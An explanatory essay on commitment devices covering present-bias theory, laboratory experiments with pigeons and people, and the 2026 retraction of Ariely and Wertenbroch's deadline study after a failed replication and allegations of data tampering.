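# Commitment devices: why people pay to remove their own future options

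## What is a commitment device, and why is it odd to pay for one?

On his way home from Troy, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to shipwreck, without dying. He stops his crew's ears with wax, has them bind him to the mast, and orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. While he still trusts his own judgment, he removes a choice that he expects to make badly later.

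A commitment device is something a person sets up in advance that removes some of their own later options or makes them harder or more expensive to choose. In *Commitment Contracts*, a review of the theory and the field evidence, Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009) mention everyday examples, such as people who cut up their credit cards, carry a fixed sum of cash to a party, keep no alcohol in the house, or take a motel room for the day to get some writing done. Decision theorists call the options a person will be able to choose from later that person's menu. The people in these examples all go to some trouble, and often some expense, to shorten their own menus.

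An arrangement that limits a person's future options is not always a commitment device. Someone who buys a concert ticket a month ahead has tied up money and an evening, but usually just wants a seat. Someone who buys one chocolate bar instead of a box that costs less per bar may be avoiding a week of eating chocolate, or may only want one bar. Bryan and colleagues conclude that whether an arrangement is a commitment device depends on why the person entered into it, so it can't be determined from the terms alone. This makes the evidence harder to interpret, since a researcher usually sees the purchase and not the motive. They also exclude restrictions that people accept in order to influence someone else, such as committing to an opera date to keep a husband away from a football game. Broader usage includes those cases too, under the name strategic commitment.

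Commitment devices can also be hard or soft. A hard commitment either removes an option, as Odysseus's ropes did, or imposes a real loss, as when a saver forfeits interest for missing a monthly instalment. A soft commitment has only psychological or social consequences, such as embarrassment in front of friends or guilt at raiding an account labelled "Hawaiian Vacation". Bryan and colleagues treat the distinction as a matter of degree and concede that existing theories explain soft commitments poorly, even though these seem to be more common.

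Pure commitment is a restriction that brings no side benefit, such as extra interest or a tax advantage. People often accept restrictions for the sake of what comes with them. A mortgage forces its holder to save every month, but the holder mostly wanted the house. The economist Strotz gave an example nearer the pure case in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956). He admitted to taking his academic salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, "although I could use the interest!" He gave up the interest so that he could not spend the money earlier. He saw the same motive in Christmas Clubs, bank accounts into which people paid all year for December's spending, at rates of return that he thought were hard to justify otherwise.

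### Why a longer menu should never hurt

Strotz's salary is odd because of a principle that looks too obvious to need stating. Suppose a woman will choose tomorrow from a menu A, and someone offers to add the options on another menu, B. Write V(A) for what it is worth to her today to face menu A tomorrow, and A ∪ B for the menu that holds the options of both. Then

$$V(A \cup B) \ge \max\{V(A),\, V(B)\}$$

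With the longer menu, she can ignore B and get at least V(A), or ignore A and get at least V(B).

If she already knows everything relevant, the two sides are equal, because the added option is either the one she would pick anyway or one she can ignore. If she will learn something before she chooses, the left side can be larger. For example, if she will see the weather first, having both a picnic and an indoor lunch on offer is worth more than having either alone. The difference is option value, the value now of being able to choose later, when she knows more.

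The principle holds only under three conditions. Her preferences must be stable, so that the choice she makes tomorrow is the one she would make for herself today. She must be able to pass over an option without effort or discomfort. And other people must not react to how many options she has.

In the classical model, a commitment device is at best useless. Bryan and colleagues describe a runner, Rachel, who signs a contract before a ten-mile training run, agreeing to pay a friend 1,000 dollars if she walks any of it. If her preferences are stable and she wants to run, she will run without the contract. They note that she might be indifferent to signing, but the smallest uncertainty should put her off, because she may twist an ankle and owe the money anyway. A lecturer on MIT OpenCourseWare makes the same point about promising someone 100 dollars if a paper is not finished by the end of the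 week. The promise has no benefit in the classical model, and the writer might fall ill and have to pay. Paying to enter such a contract would make even less sense.

### Present bias

The commonest explanation gives up the condition of stable preferences. Present bias means giving extra weight to whatever happens now, so that people make plans and then reverse them when their moment comes. Economists usually write it with two numbers, β (beta) and δ (delta):

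$$U_t = u_t + \beta\left(\delta u_{t+1} + \delta^2 u_{t+2} + \delta^3 u_{t+3} + \dots\right)$$

Here $u_t$ is a person's well-being on day t alone, and $U_t$ is the value the person puts, on day t, on that day and all later days. The δ term is ordinary impatience, which marks down each further day at the same rate. The β term is an extra markdown on everything after today. The person is present-biased if β is below 1, and the formula is the standard model if β equals 1.

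Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice Theory*, a set of lecture notes, works the formula through for exercise. The session costs 6 units of well-being on the day and returns 8 the day after. Take β as 1/2 and δ as 1, so that all the discounting falls between today and everything later. A day ahead, both the cost and the benefit lie in the future, β marks both down alike, and the session is worth

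$$\tfrac{1}{2}(8 - 6) = 1.$$

It is worth doing, and she plans to do it. On the day itself the cost is immediate and only the benefit gets the markdown:

$$-6 + \tfrac{1}{2}(8) = -2.$$

So she skips it, though only a night has passed and she has learned nothing new about exercise. That evening, a session the next day is again worth 1 to her.

Halving the value of the whole future is a strong assumption, but her preference also reverses with weaker discounting. With a β of 2/3, which Laibson gives as an example, the session is still worth about −0.7 on the day. She goes only if β is 3/4 or more.

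Plain impatience, however severe, does not produce the same effect. If β is 1 and δ is 0.7, the session is worth −0.4 on the day and about −0.3 the day before, so she never plans it and never breaks a plan. If δ is 0.9, it is worth 1.2 on the day and about 1.1 the day before, so she plans it and does it. In both cases the value shrinks with distance but keeps the same sign. Strotz proved more generally that, in his framework, discounting at a constant rate is the only kind under which people who keep reconsidering their plans always confirm them. He called this the harmony case. In his example, someone who in 1956 divides spending between 1957 and 1958, and discounts at a constant rate, will find the same division right when 1957 arrives. Such a person is time-consistent, meaning that they carry out earlier plans unless they get new information.

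The larger-menu principle can now fail. Today, she values a menu for tomorrow at 1 if it contains only exercising and at 0 if it contains only skipping. A menu with both options is also worth 0, because she will skip, so it is worth less than the exercise-only menu. She cannot simply ignore the option to skip, because she will make the choice tomorrow, when her weights are different.

### Knowing it about oneself

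Whether she does anything about this depends on how she expects to behave. In later notation, β̂ is the β she believes she will have. A sophisticated person has the right belief (β̂ = β). She foresees that she will skip the session, and would pay up to 1 today for a device that forces her to go. If the fee were due tomorrow, she would agree to as much as 2, because she also discounts tomorrow's payment by half. A naive person believes her present bias will be gone by tomorrow (β̂ = 1). She expects the session to be worth −6 + 8 = 2 when the time comes, so she would pay nothing for the device. Laibson illustrates the difference with gyms. The naive person joins and never goes, while the sophisticated person, with no way to force herself to go, does not join.

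The partly naive person falls in between. She knows she is present-biased but underestimates how much, and she is the one a commitment device can hurt. Suppose her true β is 1/2 but she believes it is 0.6. She expects the session to feel like −6 + 0.6 × 8 = −1.2 on the day, so she signs a contract that charges her 1.5 on the spot if she skips. When the day comes, the session feels like −6 + 0.5 × 8 = −2, so she skips it and loses the 1.5. To get her to go, the penalty would have to exceed 2 if charged on the spot, or 4 if charged a day later, because she discounts later costs by half. Bryan and colleagues point out that firms can profit from such customers by selling them commitments too weak to hold.

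Self-knowledge can be very valuable even when no commitment device is for sale. Laibson, borrowing from Rabin and O'Donoghue's *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), imagines a project that costs 1 if done immediately and 50% more with each period of delay, up to a final deadline. With β at 1/2, a cost of 1.5 next period feels like 0.75 now, so waiting one period always looks better than acting at once. A naive person therefore keeps waiting until the deadline, and if that is five periods away, the project costs about 7.6. A sophisticated person sees that waiting two periods is worse than acting now, because a cost of 2.25 two periods away feels like 1.125. Working back from the same deadline, they do the project after one period, at a cost of 1.5.

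Sophistication does not always help, though. When an activity has immediate rewards and later drawbacks, Rabin and O'Donoghue find that sophistication makes people act even sooner than their present bias alone would. Someone who expects to give in tomorrow has less reason to resist today.

The woman who would pay 1 today to force the session would pay up to 2 tomorrow to get out of it. Odysseus has the same problem, which is why his orders to the crew cover what to do when he begs for release. Collins, in the teaching page *Commitment*, applies the β-δ formula to the story and finds the same pattern. From a distance, the Sirens and the rest of his life are both in the future and he prefers to live, but up close the song is immediate and he would jump. A commitment device therefore has to hold even when its owner asks to be released. Strotz regarded the later regret as part of precommitting,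 since "otherwise precommitment would have had no purpose".

The formula does not determine which of the two valuations should prevail. According to the review, the contract makes Rachel better off only if she is right about running when she signs it. She may be wrong then, because pain fades in memory, and at mile seven she could well know better how much running hurts.

### Strotz and Schelling

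The idea entered economics in two separate papers in the mid-1950s. Strotz, who opened his with Odysseus's orders to the crew, asked whether people who were free to reconsider a spending plan would stick to it, even if everything turned out as they expected. He answered that in general they would not. Those who don't foresee this become spendthrifts. Those who do can "precommit", by closing off future options or arranging a penalty for themselves, or they can settle for the best plan they will actually follow. Strotz thought precommitment perfectly rational and was puzzled that people don't do more of it. He attributed this to risk and uncertainty, which also make people willing to pay for more options. The puzzle has lasted, and Laibson (2015) still noted that experimental subjects rarely offer a significant price to have their choices reduced.

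Thomas Schelling, then at Yale, came to commitment devices through negotiation, where limiting your own options can change what other people do. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself", as when a house buyer makes an enforceable bet that he will not go above a certain price and lets the seller see it. The buyer has stable preferences and no trouble with self-control, and he gains from having fewer options only because the seller can see that he has bound himself. Schelling later wrote, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993), that the idea came to him in graduate school from reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, not the book itself, and that he watched it at work in foreign-aid and military negotiations for five years before writing it down. He eventually connected bargaining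 with self-control, and by 1993 was applying self-commitment to what he called problems of self-management.

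## Do pigeons and people give up later choices in the laboratory?

Present bias gives an animal or a person a reason to remove a temptation before it arrives. Outside the laboratory, researchers rarely know what else comes with a restriction. An experimenter can set the rewards and delays and make the missing option the only difference between two paths.

In *Commitment, choice and self-control*, Rachlin and Green (1972) offered pigeons either 2 seconds at a grain feeder immediately or 4 seconds after a 4-second wait. The birds invariably took the small, immediate reward. Rachlin and Green then added an earlier choice, T seconds before the original one. One option led to the same choice between the two rewards, and the other led only to the large, delayed reward. When T was short, the birds kept both rewards available and then took the small one. When T was long, they gave up the later choice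 by taking the option that led only to the large reward.

This was a hard commitment because the small reward was not available on that path. There was no fee for committing, and the birds ended up with twice as much grain. They gave up an immediate reward that they otherwise took whenever they could get it.

George Ainslie's *Impulse control in pigeons* (1974) tested whether pigeons would act to restrict their own later choices. Pecking a key brought a small amount of food immediately, and leaving the key alone brought a larger amount later. Most of the birds pecked on more than 95% of trials. Ainslie then lit a key of a different colour earlier in the trial, and pecking it kept the tempting key from becoming available. Only three of the ten birds learned to peck the early key consistently, which forced them to wait for the larger reward. They left the early key alone when pecking it did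 not remove the temptation, so they weren't pecking it just because it was lit.

### Why a constant discount rate cannot produce the reversal

Plain impatience cannot explain the pigeons' reversal, just as it could not explain the broken exercise plan. If a bird discounts each second of delay by the same factor δ, then from T seconds away the small reward is worth $2\delta^{T}$ and the large one $4\delta^{T+4}$, taking seconds of grain as the measure of value. The ratio of the large to the small is

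$$\frac{4\delta^{T+4}}{2\delta^{T}} = 2\delta^{4}$$

and T has dropped out. A bird that prefers the small reward when T is zero must therefore prefer it at every distance. It doesn't matter whether 4 seconds of grain is really worth twice as much to a pigeon as 2 seconds, because any other pair of values would leave T out of the ratio too.

The reversal needs a curve that falls steeply at first and more gently later. The usual candidate is a hyperbola, in which an amount A delayed by D seconds is worth

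$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kD}$$

with k setting how steep the curve is. Take k as 1, a value chosen only for illustration. With no delay before the choice, the small reward is worth 2 and the large one 4/5, so the small one wins easily. At three seconds' distance each is worth 0.5. At ten seconds the small reward is worth about 0.18 and the large one about 0.27, and the bird does better, by its own valuation at that moment, to lose the small one.

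The β-δ formula, with its single drop between now and later, also produces a reversal, so the pigeons' choices do not establish the exact shape of the discount curve. Mazur's (1994) *Effects of intertrial reinforcers on self-control choice* more directly supports the hyperbola. The results of its three experiments were generally consistent with a model in which the effect of any event after a choice declines hyperbolically with the time since that choice.

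A pigeon can learn to commit itself through repeated trials, without foreseeing temptation the way a sophisticated person does. It needs only to learn that one key leads to a lot of grain after a long wait and that the other leads, in practice, to a little grain somewhat sooner. If it discounts delayed rewards hyperbolically, it will peck the first key when both outcomes are far off.

Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2012), in *Don't Let Me Do That!*, make a version of this idea precise using temporal-difference reinforcement learning, a method in which a learner repeatedly corrects its estimate of how good a situation is, using the reward and the situation that come next. They argue that the best explanation of precommitment is a decision system that discounts at several rates. Averaging several constant-rate discount curves gives a curve much like a hyperbola. The impatient components dominate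 when food is close but have almost no influence when it is far off, so the patient ones then determine the choice. The system can therefore favour the path without the small reward early on, even though no part of it predicts that it would later give in to that reward.

In *Commitment using punishment* (1996), Green and Rachlin let pigeons choose a path that led to the larger, later food but on which they could still take the smaller, sooner food and be punished for it. The birds chose this path more often as the delay before it grew, and then occasionally took the small food and the punishment anyway. Someone who had signed a contract with too small a penalty would be in the same position, although a pigeon's occasional lapse may be just an error.

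### Removing the option for free

Crockett, Braams and colleagues (2013), in *Restricting Temptations*, ran a version for people, with pictures of women in lingerie and swimwear as rewards. The subjects, all heterosexual men, rated the pictures beforehand. On each trial, a subject could immediately see a picture he had rated low, or wait about 4, 7 or 10 seconds for one he had rated high. He knew that every trial lasted 19 seconds whatever he chose, so he could not finish sooner by taking the immediate picture.

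The experimenters varied what happened to the low-rated picture during the wait. In one condition it stayed available, and the man had to resist it. In another he could say at the start that he would wait, but could still change his mind. In the precommitment condition he could remove the low-rated picture before the wait began. Men saw more of the high-rated pictures when they could precommit than in either of the other two conditions. This held for 58 men in Cambridge and for 20 more who did the task in a brain scanner in Amsterdam. The Cambridge men also saw more high-rated pictures when they could precommit than when they made a plain choice between the two pictures, in which choosing to wait was already final. In Amsterdam this difference was not significant.

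Crockett and colleagues also report that more impulsive men gained more from precommitment, with correlations of 0.62 in Cambridge and 0.50 in Amsterdam. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because they measured impulsivity by how often a man gave in when he had to resist, and measured his gain against an average that included those same trials. A man who gave in unusually often on those trials, for whatever reason, would score high on both measures.

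The scans showed that the lateral frontopolar cortex, an area at the very front of the brain, was more active when men made a binding choice to wait than when they made the same choice without being bound. Its activity was also more closely correlated with that of regions that were active when men resisted the low-rated picture. Crockett and colleagues suggest that people use the frontopolar area to anticipate failures of willpower and arrange to avoid them. The data fit this explanation, but they are correlations in 20 men, and earlier studies had linked the same area to comparing courses of action in general.

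Studer, Koch and colleagues (2018), in *Conquering the inner couch potato*, tested whether people remove options because they fear giving in. They kept the pictures and the waiting, and added a task in which the better picture required 2, 4 or 6 hard squeezes of a hand grip. On half the trials, the men could first remove the easy option. They removed it 52% of the time when the better picture took effort and 49% of the time when it took waiting. On the other trials, they abandoned the better picture after choosing it on only 0.5% of trials in the effort task and 1.7% in the waiting task.

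Those figures make it hard to believe that the men were guarding against a lapse. Studer and colleagues compared two formulas for how much a man should want to precommit. Let L be the value to him of the better picture, after marking it down for the effort or the wait, and S the value of the easy one. If he precommits because he expects his willpower to fail, the value of doing so is

$$\iota S - L$$

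where ι (iota) is the share of the easy picture's pull that remains after he has tried to suppress it. If he precommits to make the better option feel less costly, by getting rid of what he would be passing up, the value is

$$L - S.$$

The first formula predicts that a man will precommit most when he likes the easy picture almost as much as the better one, while the second predicts that he will do so when he clearly prefers the better one. The men's choices followed the second pattern, and the second formula fitted them better in both tasks.

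Another explanation fits. There was no penalty for removing the easy picture, so a man who was sure he wanted the other one might have removed it simply as a way of choosing. In the effort task, eleven men removed it every time and ten never did, and the standard model is consistent with both patterns.

Offering the restriction modestly raised the men's estimated chance of getting the better picture, from 79% to 83% in the effort task and from 71% to 77% in the waiting task. Abandoned choices were too rare to account for most of either gain, so the gains must have come mainly from men choosing the better picture more often in the first place.

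### Temptation or uncertainty

People can also appear to reverse their preferences because they don't know whether a promised reward will arrive. Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, illustrates this with a choice between 100 dollars now and 150 dollars in a year, and the same choice with both payments delayed by three months. Suppose the person promising the money is equally likely to be certain to stay solvent or to have a 50% chance of going bankrupt each quarter. The 150 dollars in a year is then worth about 80 dollars on average, so it makes sense to take the 100 now. With both payments three months later, the 100 is worth 75 on average and the 150 about 77, so it makes sense to wait for the larger sum.

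This looks just like present bias, but the person in the example has none. If the promisor is still in business after the three months, it is more likely that they were sound all along, so the 150 dollars is now worth about 103. The person therefore sticks to the plan, while a present-biased person would take the 100. An experiment that asks all its questions on one day can't distinguish the two people.

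This explanation does not work for Rachlin and Green's pigeons. If a bird chose the large reward in advance only because the delays were risky, it would still want that reward after waiting T seconds safely. But when the pigeons could choose at that point, they took the small one.

Experimenters can ask people whether they want to commit or stay flexible. People who expect to give in to temptation should value commitment, while those who expect to learn something should value flexibility. Casari (2009), in *Pre-commitment and flexibility in a time decision experiment*, offered subjects both options to test which explanation accounts for reversals. He found "widespread commitment" and favoured present-biased preferences as the explanation. The results in his 2006 working paper were more mixed. Constant-rate discounting could not account for two-thirds of the subjects, but there was demand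 for flexibility as well as commitment.

Flexibility was more popular in *Choice Reversal without Temptation* (Casari and Dragone, 2015), an experiment designed to exclude temptation. Subjects had to listen to 20 minutes of annoying noise, and ranked three dates for it: that day, two weeks later, or four weeks later. About two-thirds wanted the noise immediately, although discounting of any kind should make people put off something unpleasant. Casari and Dragone then auctioned the right to revise the ranking in two weeks. The higher bidder in each pair won and paid the other's bid, so nobody gained by bidding less than the right was worth to them. Of the 114 people with a recorded decision, 44 wanted the right to revise. Many subjects changed their plans, and Casari and Dragone think uncertainty about how subjects would feel later most likely played a substantial part. The 44 were offering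 money to keep their options open, as the standard theory expects when there is something to learn.

Cofone applied Casari's logic to 357 people across the United States. They could have a 7-dollar Starbucks voucher if they let a website publish their name and favourite drink, or a 5-dollar voucher if they did not. They could choose immediately or wait a week for more information about the website. One group could do either for free, a second lost a dollar from the voucher for waiting, and a third lost a dollar for choosing immediately.

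| | Private voucher now | Published voucher now | Decide later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 30 | 63 | 26 |
| Waiting costs 1 dollar | 24 | 77 | 17 |
| Deciding now costs 1 dollar | 12 | 35 | 73 |

Cofone reads these results as a preference for flexibility. Among those who had to pay, 14% gave up a dollar to decide later and 10% gave up a dollar to lock in the private voucher. With groups of about 120, chance could easily produce that gap. Many more people waited when deciding immediately cost a dollar, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because waiting then also meant a bigger voucher.

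The design also left little room for present bias, because all the vouchers arrived on the same day, a week after the later decision, so neither kind was an immediate reward. Of the 47 people who paid a dollar to decide immediately, 35 chose the voucher that published their name, so they can hardly have been paying to protect themselves from the temptation to publish it. They may have wanted to be done with the decision, and some of the 12 who locked in their privacy may have paid for the same reason.

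## Do people set themselves binding deadlines, and do the deadlines help?

Self-set deadlines are a more demanding test of whether people want commitment devices than the laboratory choice to remove a picture. The men who removed a picture were bound by their choice for 19 seconds, whereas a student who promises in the first week of term to hand in a paper by the fifth week has weeks to regret it, and loses marks if the paper is late. Researchers can also check whether the deadlines help by comparing the quality of the work people hand in.

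*Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (Ariely and Wertenbroch, 2002) was the standard reference on this for more than twenty years, but its journal has now retracted it. It reported that people set themselves deadlines with penalties for missing them, that these deadlines improve their work, and that people don't set them as well as they could. People can want a deadline without benefiting from it, and newer experiments support the first finding much better than the second.

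### What the 2002 paper claimed

Study 1 took place in an executive course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where 99 professionals had to write three short papers. One section had fixed dates, with a paper due at the end of each third of the course. In the other, students chose their own dates at the start, could not change them, and lost 1% of a paper's grade for each day they were late. Choosing an early date brought no advantage, because the instructor gave no feedback until the end and students could finish early without committing to a date. Even so, only 12 students chose the last day for all three papers. Final grades were about three points higher, out of 100, in the section with fixed dates.

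In Study 2, sixty students proofread three texts for pay. Each text was about ten pages long, came from a program that imitates postmodern academic prose, and contained 100 planted errors. The students earned 10 cents for every error they found and lost a dollar for every day they were late. Twenty had one text due each week for three weeks, twenty set their own deadlines within the three weeks, and twenty had all three texts due on the last day. Ariely and Wertenbroch reported that the students with weekly deadlines found the most errors, were the least late and earned the most. Those with only the final deadline did worst, and those who set their own deadlines came in between.

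They concluded that people know they procrastinate and bind themselves against it, but not tightly enough. This is how a partly naive person would behave.

### The replication

Kyle Hyndman and Alberto Bisin repeated Study 2 as closely as they could without the original instructions, which Ariely told them he no longer had. *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance”* (2026) reports that changing the deadlines had a negligible effect on performance. According to their 2025 working paper of the same title, they randomly assigned 124 people to the same three conditions and doubled the stakes, to 20 cents an error and 2 dollars a day for lateness. They promised everyone a 10-dollar participation fee but held back half of it to cover late penalties, so that nobody could end up owing money.

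Nearly everyone who could set deadlines did so. Hyndman and Bisin's 2024 draft reports a first run of the experiment with 120 people, 40 of whom could set binding deadlines. Of those 40, 37 set one for each of the first two texts and 35 set one for the third. In the second run, people who set deadlines put them on average 11.6, 7.8 and 4.2 days before the end of the three weeks. They could have privately planned to finish by those dates without risking a penalty.

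It is harder to judge how much they wanted the restriction. In the first run, people who came on a Friday set their first two deadlines 12.6 and 7.6 days before the end, while those who came the following Tuesday set theirs 4.7 and 3.0 days before. The same two people ran both sessions with the same procedure, and Hyndman and Bisin could not explain the gap. The groups were small, at 21 and 19 people, but if people had a settled idea of how much control they needed, which session they attended should not have mattered so much. Some may have filled in reasonable-looking dates only because someone asked for them.

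The deadlines did not improve the work. Hyndman and Bisin compared the three groups with the F statistic, which is large when groups differ by more than expected from the variation within them. F had to exceed about 3.07 to be significant, but it was 0.18 for errors found, 0.35 for days late and 0.22 for pay. The conclusion was the same when the analysis included only people who finished all three texts, about four in ten participants. In the 2002 data, by contrast, every student finished everything.

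The experiment cannot rule out a modest benefit. Hyndman and Bisin chose their group sizes to detect the very large effects in the 2002 data. With about 40 people per group, an experiment will more often than not miss a true difference smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations. The first run also found no effect, so a large benefit is very unlikely.

### What was wrong with the original data

Hyndman had asked for the original data in 2006, when he was a doctoral student, and received three spreadsheets from Ariely's MIT email address. In 2023 he sent them to Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson, behavioural scientists who write the blog Data Colada. In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* (2026), they first confirmed that the Study 2 file reproduced the published paper's averages. They then found four things for which they had no innocent explanation.

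Students with weekly deadlines made 136.1 corrections on average, and students with only a final deadline made 71.1. This difference of 2.5 standard deviations is implausibly large. Simonsohn and colleagues put the difference in height between men and women at about 1.8 standard deviations.

The data also contained duplicates. Of the 20 students with only a final deadline, 18 had exactly the same number of corrections on each of the three texts as another student in the same group. The identification numbers in each matching pair were always ten apart, and neither of the other groups contained any such pairs.

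The remaining two anomalies show up best next to the replication, where real people did nearly the same task.

| | 2002 data | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between corrections on one text and on another | 0.03 to 0.27 | 0.74 to 0.90 |
| Correlation between minutes spent on one text and on another | 0.05 to 0.17 | 0.79 to 0.95 |
| Correlations among five ratings of the task, such as liking and interest | −0.29 to 0.18 | 0.63 to 0.92 |
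| Share of time estimates that were round numbers | 11.7% | 85% |

People who are good at finding errors in one text should also be good at finding them in the next, and people who estimate how long they worked usually give round numbers, such as 30 minutes rather than 32. Neither pattern appeared in the 2002 data. About 10% of the estimates would be round by chance alone.

Some of these anomalies are related. When scores on three texts are nearly uncorrelated, good and bad scores cancel out and the totals vary less, which makes any difference between groups larger when measured in standard deviations. If the three scores had been as strongly correlated as in the replication, the totals would have varied about 1.4 times as much, and the effect would have been about 1.8 standard deviations. That is still implausibly large for a change of deadlines, and the weak correlation does not explain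 the twins.

Hyndman and Bisin had noticed another problem years earlier. The published earnings did not match what the payment rule gives for the published average errors and lateness, and under that rule many students should have lost money. When they asked Ariely about this in 2014, he answered that, as far as he remembered, there had been no participation fee and the problem had never come up.

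Study 1 had a different problem. In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)* (2026), Simonsohn and colleagues worked out how the instructor had calculated the final grades. In the section with fixed dates, every final grade was the average of five component grades, counting participation as full marks for everyone. In the section where students chose their own dates, the same rule gave exactly the grade in the spreadsheet for 36 of 49 students. For the other 13, the spreadsheet grade was exactly 4 or 10 points higher, or exactly 6, 10 or 20 points lower.

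Twelve of those 13 differences favoured one of the paper's claims, that students who spread out their own deadlines did almost as well as students with fixed dates. An earlier version, from 2001, did not include this claim. The journal's reviews, which Wertenbroch still had, show that a reviewer asked for such evidence and that the editor repeated the request. The statistical test in the 2001 version matches the recalculated grades, while the published test matches the grades in the spreadsheet. Simonsohn and colleagues infer that someone altered the grades between the two versions. With the recalculated grades, students who spread out their deadlines averaged 84.9, clearly below the 88.8 of those with fixed dates.

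The changes did not alter the section's average, so the three-point gap between the two sections does not depend on them. The gap is still weak evidence for fixed deadlines, because the study compared two whole classes, which could have differed in other ways. Bisin and Hyndman (2020), in *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment*, had also looked at the spreadsheet and found no significant difference in grades on the three papers to which the deadlines applied. The gap was in the final grades, which included other work.

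### The retraction

Simonsohn and colleagues sent drafts of their analyses to everyone involved on 20 July 2026, five days after the replication came out. They allege that someone "severely tampered with or fabricated" the Study 2 data and deliberately altered the Study 1 grades. They do not name the person they think did it.

Wertenbroch replied that he had never had the data from either study and that the evidence of tampering was convincing. He believed that "much or all of the data" are false. On 23 July he asked the journal *Psychological Science* for a retraction, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted*.

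In October 2024, Ariely refused to let Hyndman and Bisin publish a summary of their analysis of the files, arguing among other things that the files might not contain the actual data. In *An Update*, a statement of 7 August, Ariely (2026) acknowledged "serious anomalies" and wrote that neither his records nor his memory was sufficient to answer the questions. In a video on 31 August, the day the first of the two analyses appeared, he said that the data "cannot be trusted" and that he was not sure how this had happened.

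The journal published its retraction notice on 2 September, citing the replication and both analyses. Ynetnews' *Influential Dan Ariely study retracted after researchers flag possible data manipulation* reports that the journal could not confirm that the data were authentic or complete, and that both authors agreed to the retraction. Simonsohn and colleagues allege that the data were tampered with, and Wertenbroch accepts this. The notice did not establish who, if anyone, had changed the data. Simine Vazire, the journal's editor-in-chief, told Retraction Watch that the failed replication alone would not have been grounds for retraction.

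The retraction removes the paper's evidence on whether people set themselves binding deadlines and whether the deadlines help, because the dates that students supposedly chose come from the same files as their grades and corrections. Wertenbroch argues that there is still evidence of demand for deadlines, because Hyndman and Bisin found it again with new participants. That seems right, at least for deadlines with a two-dollar penalty.

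### When a missed deadline costs the whole payment

In the proofreading studies, someone who missed a deadline lost a little money for each day of delay but could still hand in the work. Bisin and Hyndman (2020) made lateness much more expensive in an experiment at New York University. Students had to put lists of 150 or 200 words into alphabetical order, whenever they liked over the following days. Each list took up to an hour or so. Some students had a week to do one list for 20 dollars, and others had two weeks to do three lists for 15 dollars each. A list not finished by its deadline earned nothing, even if the student had chosen that deadline.

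Fewer people wanted deadlines on these terms, but many still did. With one list, 31% of those who could set an earlier deadline did so. With three lists, the share who set an earlier deadline for the first list was 62% in the middle of term and 33% at the end of term, when students presumably had less time. An earlier deadline could only reduce a student's chance of being paid, unless the student needed it to get started.

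| Share of lists finished | Self-set deadlines | Imposed, evenly spaced deadlines | Final deadline only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One list in a week | 57.1% | not tested | 45.6% |
| Three lists in two weeks | 36.8% | 40.6% | 47.0% |

With three lists, students who could set their own deadlines finished significantly fewer lists than students who had only the final deadline. With one list, they did better, but the difference could easily be chance. These figures include everyone who was offered the choice, even those who turned it down. Counting only the students who set deadlines could make the comparison unfair, because they may have been the ones most likely to fail in any case. They described themselves as less conscientious than the others did.

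Imposed deadlines did worse still in an experiment by Burger, Charness and Lynham (2011), in *Field and online experiments on self-control*. Students could earn 95 dollars by studying for 75 hours over five weeks in a monitored place. Some had no deadline until the end, while others also had to complete a minimum number of hours in each of the earlier weeks. The task was long and dull enough to make procrastination a serious danger, but according to Hyndman and Bisin's summary, more than 60% of the students without weekly minimums earned the money, compared with only about 40% of those with them. Students could not choose their deadlines, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have wanted any.

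### The cost of losing a cheaper day

A deadline takes away days, and some of those days might have been good ones for doing the work. Suppose a student has to do a task that costs her 2 units of effort on a quiet day and 8 on a busy day. Half of all days are quiet, and she finds out each morning which kind of day it is. If she has to do it today, it costs her 5 on average. If she has two days, she can do it today if today is quiet and otherwise take her chances tomorrow, which brings the expected cost down to

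$$\tfrac{1}{2}(2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(5) = 3.5.$$

With three days, it falls to 2.75. If she is time-consistent, she should never set a deadline, because each day it removes makes the task more burdensome. This loss of option value is the drawback of committing.

Now suppose that she is present-biased, with a β of 1/2, and has three days. If the first day is quiet, working costs her 2 immediately, while waiting feels like half of 3.5, or 1.75, so she waits. On the second day, waiting feels like half of 5, or 2.5, so she works if the day is quiet. Her expected cost is 3.5, the same as if she had only two days. A deadline one day earlier would therefore leave her expected cost unchanged, and a deadline two days earlier would raise it to 5.

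So present bias alone is not enough to make a deadline worthwhile in this example. Waiting must also do some harm of its own, as it did in Rabin and O'Donoghue's example, where an earlier deadline would have left the naive person much better off. Waiting also does harm when someone has to write three papers in the last week, since each makes the others harder. But someone proofreading three short texts or sorting three lists may lose little by leaving them late, and then a deadline only takes away chances to do the work.

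Bisin and Hyndman's records of when students finished fit this account. Many students with evenly spaced deadlines finished just before each one. When the first and second lists were due, this group had done at least as well on them as the students with only a final deadline. But they could not work on those lists after the deadlines, while the other students kept finishing theirs and were ahead on all three lists by the end.

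Mistakes made the lost time matter more, because the software rejected any list that contained one without showing where it was, and students often needed several attempts. Those who started within a few hours of a deadline completed the list less than half the time, while those who started a week or more ahead completed it at least 70% of the time. More capable students may have started earlier, which would explain part of the difference. Of the students who tried the first list and abandoned it, 92% never attempted the second.

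Before they began, students with three lists put their chance of finishing all of them at between 83% and 90% on average, but fewer than four in ten finished the third. Bisin and Hyndman think this overconfidence helps to explain why students accepted deadlines that hurt them, since someone who is sure of meeting a deadline sees little risk in accepting one. They also think students underestimated their own self-control. When there were three lists and only a final deadline, the students whose survey answers resembled those of the deadline-setters worked no later than anyone else. That argument depends on such answers being a sign of present bias, which the survey did not measure directly.

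The best evidence that a restriction can improve academic work comes from limits on distraction rather than from deadlines. In a 2018 trial with 657 students in a large online course, the economist Richard Patterson gave some of them software that let them set limits in advance on their time at distracting websites. Compared with students who received no such tool, they spent 24% more time on the course, got grades 0.29 standard deviations higher and were 40% more likely to complete it. Two other tools, one that reminded students after they had spent time on distracting sites and one that let them block those sites when they sat down to study, had no clear effect. Unlike deadlines, the limits left students free to study on whichever days suited them.

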